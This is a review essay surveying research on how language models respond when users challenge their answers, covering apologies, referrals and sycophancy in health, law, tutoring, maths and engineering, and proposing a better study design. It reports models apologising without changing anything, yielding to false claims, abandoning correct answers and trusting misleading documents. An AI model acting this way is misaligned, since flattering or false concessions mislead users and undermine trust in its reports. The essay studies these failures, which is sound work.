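Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested how 14 models reply when a user rejects their answer. They prepared 30 questions in each of seven domains: health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. In each domain, ten asked for a fact, ten for an explanation and ten for advice. Each model answered each question once, and the researchers then separately attached various objections to that same answer, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". They used template objections regardless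 of whether the answer was right. This produced 32,340 replies.

A language model classified the replies. It agreed with a human annotator 97% of the time on whether a reply contained an apology, but 71% of the time on what had happened to the original claim. Two human annotators agreed with each other at about the same rate on the second question, so the categories themselves are hard to apply.

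The models apologised in 32.7% of replies, and in 58.7% of those they kept their original claim. For example, when a user doubted that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, one model said the user was right, repeated that it fell in 1989 and apologised for the error. The models kept their claim in 68.1% of replies without an apology. The table gives these figures as counts.

| Per 100 replies | Claim kept | Claim changed or dropped |
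|---|---|---|
| With an apology | 19 | 14 |
| Without an apology | 46 | 21 |

The model changed its claim 41% of the time when it apologised and 32% of the time when it didn't, so an apology gives a user only slightly more reason to think the claim has changed. Most of the changes came without an apology.

Models apologised more often as objections were worded more strongly, from 22.5% of the time after mild objections to 42.4% after strong ones. The stronger wording added no evidence, and the models did not revise their claims correspondingly more often. Alnasser and colleagues conclude that apologies mainly serve to smooth over the disagreement.

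An apology is more likely to come with a concession in some models than in others. Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 kept their original claim more than 85% of the time when they apologised. Claude Haiku 4.5 conceded more than half the time when it apologised.

### What apologies do for users

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot got a reservation time wrong, invented a reference or suggested careers based on gender stereotypes. Participants chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that explained the cause of the error and one that acknowledged the harm. They generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured the acknowledgement of harm for the biased career advice and had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference. They were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it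 got the time wrong than after it invented a reference.

The chatbot went on to fix its mistake in every conversation participants compared, so the study did not test how people react to an apology that changes nothing. Alnasser and colleagues worry that users will mistake such an apology for a correction and accept an answer the model never reconsidered.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can't really apologise. In a serious apology, a person accepts responsibility, regrets what they did and commits to doing better. Magnus and colleagues say that having something like beliefs, as some philosophers think language models do, wouldn't be enough, because an apology requires attitudes about oneself. In their example, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to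 make things right, before it had any information about what the answer concerned.

They also consider whether users could treat a chatbot's apology as a useful pretence. This works fairly well for factual statements, because pretending that a chatbot is asserting something leads the user to a claim about the world that they can check. But pretending that it is apologising only adds to the fiction about the chatbot. Whether or not the philosophical argument succeeds, users can check a corrected date but have no way to check whether a chatbot feels regret.

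### Referrals in health and law

The clearest difference between domains that Alnasser and colleagues report is in how often models referred users to an outside authority, such as a doctor or a lawyer. After a challenge, models did this in 57.3% of replies about health advice, 49.4% about legal advice and 32.7% about financial advice, but only 5.7% for factual questions and 3.0% for explanations. They suggest that models refer users elsewhere when there is an obvious professional to name. The rate was only about 14–15% in politics and religion, which have no single recognised expert.

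A referral to a professional is easy to mistake for an admission of error. In one example, a model recommended ibuprofen and similar drugs for frequent migraines. After an objection, it apologised, said that it wasn't authorised to give medical advice and told the user to see a healthcare professional. Seeing a doctor about frequent migraines is sensible, so the referral may have been an improvement, but it didn't correct a mistake or tell the user whether the recommendation contained one.

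The paper reports apology rates by model and by strength of objection, but not by domain. The researchers have published their data, so someone could calculate the rates for each domain. The design suits this comparison because every domain has the same mix of question types and objections.

Even those figures wouldn't measure how often models correct their errors. Two other language models checked all 980 initial answers to the factual questions and judged about 96% of them right. That leaves roughly 40 wrong answers, or five or six per domain with all 14 models combined. The model should therefore have kept its claim on nearly all the factual questions, and an apology for an error there was usually mistaken. The explanations and advice had no single right answer to check against.

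### Giving in to students and patients

Studies of sycophancy, in which a model yields to a user regardless of what is true, compare school subjects. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tutor a simulated student who held a common misconception. After the tutor's first reply, the student pressed for agreement by misusing advanced jargon, citing notes or a teacher, or asking not to be told they were wrong. The tutors gave in 14.1% of the time overall, most often in chemistry (17.5%) and least often in biology (10.4%).

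Each subject's figure is based on about 755 replies but only 42 misconceptions, and the failures clustered in a few of those misconceptions. A different choice of misconceptions could easily change how the subjects rank.

The students' arguments were also more persuasive in some subjects than in others. Each misconception came with its own jargon, and nearly half of the chemistry failures (63 of 132) were of the type the jargon was designed to cause. Without these, economics would rank first for failures and chemistry fourth among the six subjects. Chemists describe the same substance both as a material and as a collection of particles, which may give a student more plausible ways to confuse a tutor.

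The scoring is also uncertain. When GPT-5.2 judged its own replies, it found no sycophancy. The researchers themselves settled every disagreement between the two judging models. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found ten in which the tutor had given in. If that proportion held for all the replies both judges passed, the overall rate of sycophancy would be about nine points higher, which is more than the difference between chemistry and biology.

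Differences within a single subject can be even larger. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials in which a simulated user made a false medical claim to one of five open models, either with the question or after the model had answered correctly. The models gave in 16.6% of the time on questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk. For the other four types of question, on topics such as symptoms and treatment, the rates ranged from 1.8% to 5.5%.

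Missing knowledge explains only a small part of this gap. When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the model's instructions, the rate for questions about prevalence and risk was still 13.7%, down from 20.2%. The form of the answer may matter more, because some of these questions ask for a number, and a false number can look as plausible as the true one. The researchers did not test this explanation, and only 45 of their 500 questions were of this type.

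Other evidence suggests that the plausibility of a user's false belief does affect whether models adopt it. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, kept a patient's symptoms the same but varied the disease that the patient wrongly believed they had. On average, nine models adopted the patient's belief as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations when it was a close alternative to the truth, compared with 23.2% across all the false diagnoses. Most of the models changed their diagnosis less often as the belief became less plausible, although Gemma 3 27B adopted an invented disease half the time. Models may therefore give in more often in domains where wrong answers tend to be closer to the truth, even if they treat users the same way in every domain.

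When a patient disagreed without naming another disease, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations, more often than with most of the patients who named one. A study that counted only how often models adopt the user's belief would miss these changes.

### Law and medicine

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, conclude that misleading sources are a greater problem in law than in medicine. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, and questions about patient cases like those in medical licensing exams. The models answered without documents, with accurate documents and with documents containing subtle, misleading changes. No user challenged the answers, so the study tests whether models trust documents, and only indirectly whether they give in to people.

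The table gives the percentage of right answers for four of the models.

| | Law: no documents | Law: misleading documents | Medicine: no documents | Medicine: misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 18.8 |

The conclusion fits GPT-OSS 120B and the smaller GPT-OSS model well, but not the other models. With misleading documents, four of the seven models were more accurate in law than in medicine. Five of the seven lost more accuracy in medicine than in law, compared with answering without documents.

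The documents were also more useful to the models in law. Accurate documents raised Gemini's score by 27 points on the legal questions but by less than 3 on the medical ones. A model that has never learned how two regulations interact has little basis for rejecting a misleading account of them. The difference between law and medicine may therefore reflect how much of the material the models had learned, and how much the questions depended on the documents, more than anything about law itself.

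### Difficulty, format and familiarity

Mathematics provides better evidence about difficulty, because researchers can compare problems within one subject. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) altered problems from 2025 competitions into false statements and asked 11 models to prove them. They also tested whether each model could solve the originals. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 went along with 20.8% of the false statements when it had solved the original and 47.2% when it had not. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 32.2% and 54.8%. Only GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4 were about equally likely to go along in both cases.

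If models are more likely to accept falsehoods when they can't solve a problem, a domain with harder questions will tend to have a higher rate of sycophancy. The domains in most of the other comparisons were not matched for difficulty.

The format of a question separately affects how often models accept false statements. For each model, Petrov and colleagues compared final-answer problems with proof problems that it solved about as often. Most models were still more likely to accept a false statement when the problem called for a proof, by up to 22.5 points for Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-V3.1 was instead 18.3 points more likely to do so on final-answer problems. Comparing essay questions in one domain with short questions in another could therefore create a gap in either direction.

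The closest thing to a test of familiarity comes from engineering. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models correct solutions to 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that support many bridges and roofs. A simulated student insisted that each solution was wrong and asked where the mistake was. About half of the problems came from textbooks, which may have been in the models' training data, and the researchers wrote the rest.

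Most models defended the correct solution more often for textbook problems than for new ones. The gap was 19.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 15 for each of the three open-weight models. Difficulty is unlikely to explain much of GPT-5.6 Sol's gap, because its accuracy at solving the two sets of problems differed by at most five points. The open-weight models were about nine points less accurate at solving the new problems, so difficulty probably explains part of their gap.

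Apostolakis and colleagues suggest that models may defend familiar solutions more firmly, but they did not test whether the models had seen the textbook problems. The new problems also looked different, because about a quarter were handwritten and the rest used 30 drawing styles. Any effect of familiarity must be small for the best models on this test, since they rarely gave in. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed 98.5% of the correct solutions and GPT-6 Astra 96.5%.

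There is a similar hint in medicine. When the patient in Manoranjan and colleagues' study proposed a close alternative diagnosis, Gemma 3 changed its leading diagnosis in 79.2% of conversations. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 trained further on medical material, did so in 48.3%. Better medical knowledge may have made MedGemma less likely to switch, though the extra training could have changed its behaviour in other ways.

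None of these studies compares how often models apologise for their errors, or correct them, in well-covered and niche subjects. The truss test measures only how well models defend right answers. A model that defends fewer right answers about niche subjects might also correct more of its wrong ones, because it changes its answers more easily there. Yang and Jia's work comes closer, since retraction rates differed between their two sets of questions, but they did not choose the sets to compare coverage.

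### Asking the model, or relying on experience

A model's own account of which subjects it apologises about most is weak evidence. A model normally has no record of its conversations with other users, so it can't count its apologies. It has probably learned from its training text that chatbots struggle with obscure subjects, which makes "niche topics" a plausible answer whether or not it is true. If a user says they have noticed a pattern, a sycophantic model may agree. *Strangers to Themselves*, whose tests included whether models give in to objections, also suggests that models have no special insight into their own behaviour.

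Ping and colleagues found that when users challenged a correct medical answer, models gave in about 77% of the time if they spent more than 40% of their written reasoning re-examining that answer, and less than 2% of the time if they re-examined it little. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrived at its reply, so they can't say whether the re-examination caused the models to give in.

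Users' own experience can also mislead them, because many apologies follow an objection, and people are more likely to object when they know enough to notice an error. Suppose someone asks 1,000 questions about a familiar subject and 1,000 about an obscure one, and the model gets 50 of the first set and 300 of the second wrong. The user notices and points out 40 errors about the familiar subject and 30 about the obscure one. If the model apologises for 80% of the errors pointed out, the user will see 32 apologies about the familiar subject and 24 about the obscure one. They might conclude that the model is more willing to admit mistakes about the familiar subject, although it apologised for the same share of the errors they pointed out in each.

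### A study that would settle the question

In a better test, researchers would object in the same words to the same kinds of error in well-covered and niche subjects. They could start with pairs of questions of the same form, such as where a famous poet was born and where an obscure one was born. They could measure coverage by counting relevant training documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did, but this would require models with public training data. For each model, they would then select questions about well-covered and niche subjects so that its accuracy is the same on both sets.

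The errors would also need to be about equally close to the truth. If the model names a neighbouring town for the famous poet, its wrong answer for the obscure poet should be about as close. The researchers should also match the model's confidence, because Manoranjan and colleagues found that models gave up their most confident diagnoses less often than their other diagnoses. They should check separately whether the model can state the right answer, since it can't correct an error from memory if it never learned the fact.

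Planting errors in the model's replies would make matching easier. But models may respond differently to planted errors than to their own, so the study should include both.

Each answer, right or wrong, would then receive every follow-up, each in a separate copy of the conversation. One copy would contain no objection, to test whether the model retracts the answer unprompted. In the others, the user would ask "Are you sure?", say that the answer is wrong, or supply a reliable passage that settles the matter.

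The researchers would count apologies, corrections, referrals, and answers that the model withdraws without replacing as four separate categories. The table shows invented results for one of the follow-ups.

| Per 100 answers | Wrong answers: apologises | Wrong answers: corrects | Right answers: apologises | Right answers: abandons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered subjects | 40 | 60 | 40 | 5 |
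| Niche subjects | 40 | 30 | 40 | 20 |

This model apologises equally often in all four cases, so we can't infer anything about its errors from its apologies. But on niche subjects it corrects only half as many errors, and abandons four times as many right answers, as on other subjects.

The study would also need many different questions. It would need about 360 independent errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correction rates of 30% and 40%. Repeating a question would measure the model's behaviour on it more precisely, but wouldn't make up for having too few questions. The choice of questions matters a great deal, since Ping and colleagues found that the tendency to give in varied more between medical questions than between models.

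Matching questions for difficulty would show whether obscurity itself affects apologies and corrections, but the results wouldn't represent niche subjects as a whole. Obscure questions that a model answers as reliably as well-known ones are unusually easy for their kind. Researchers should therefore also report results for unmatched questions, which would show what users can expect in practice.
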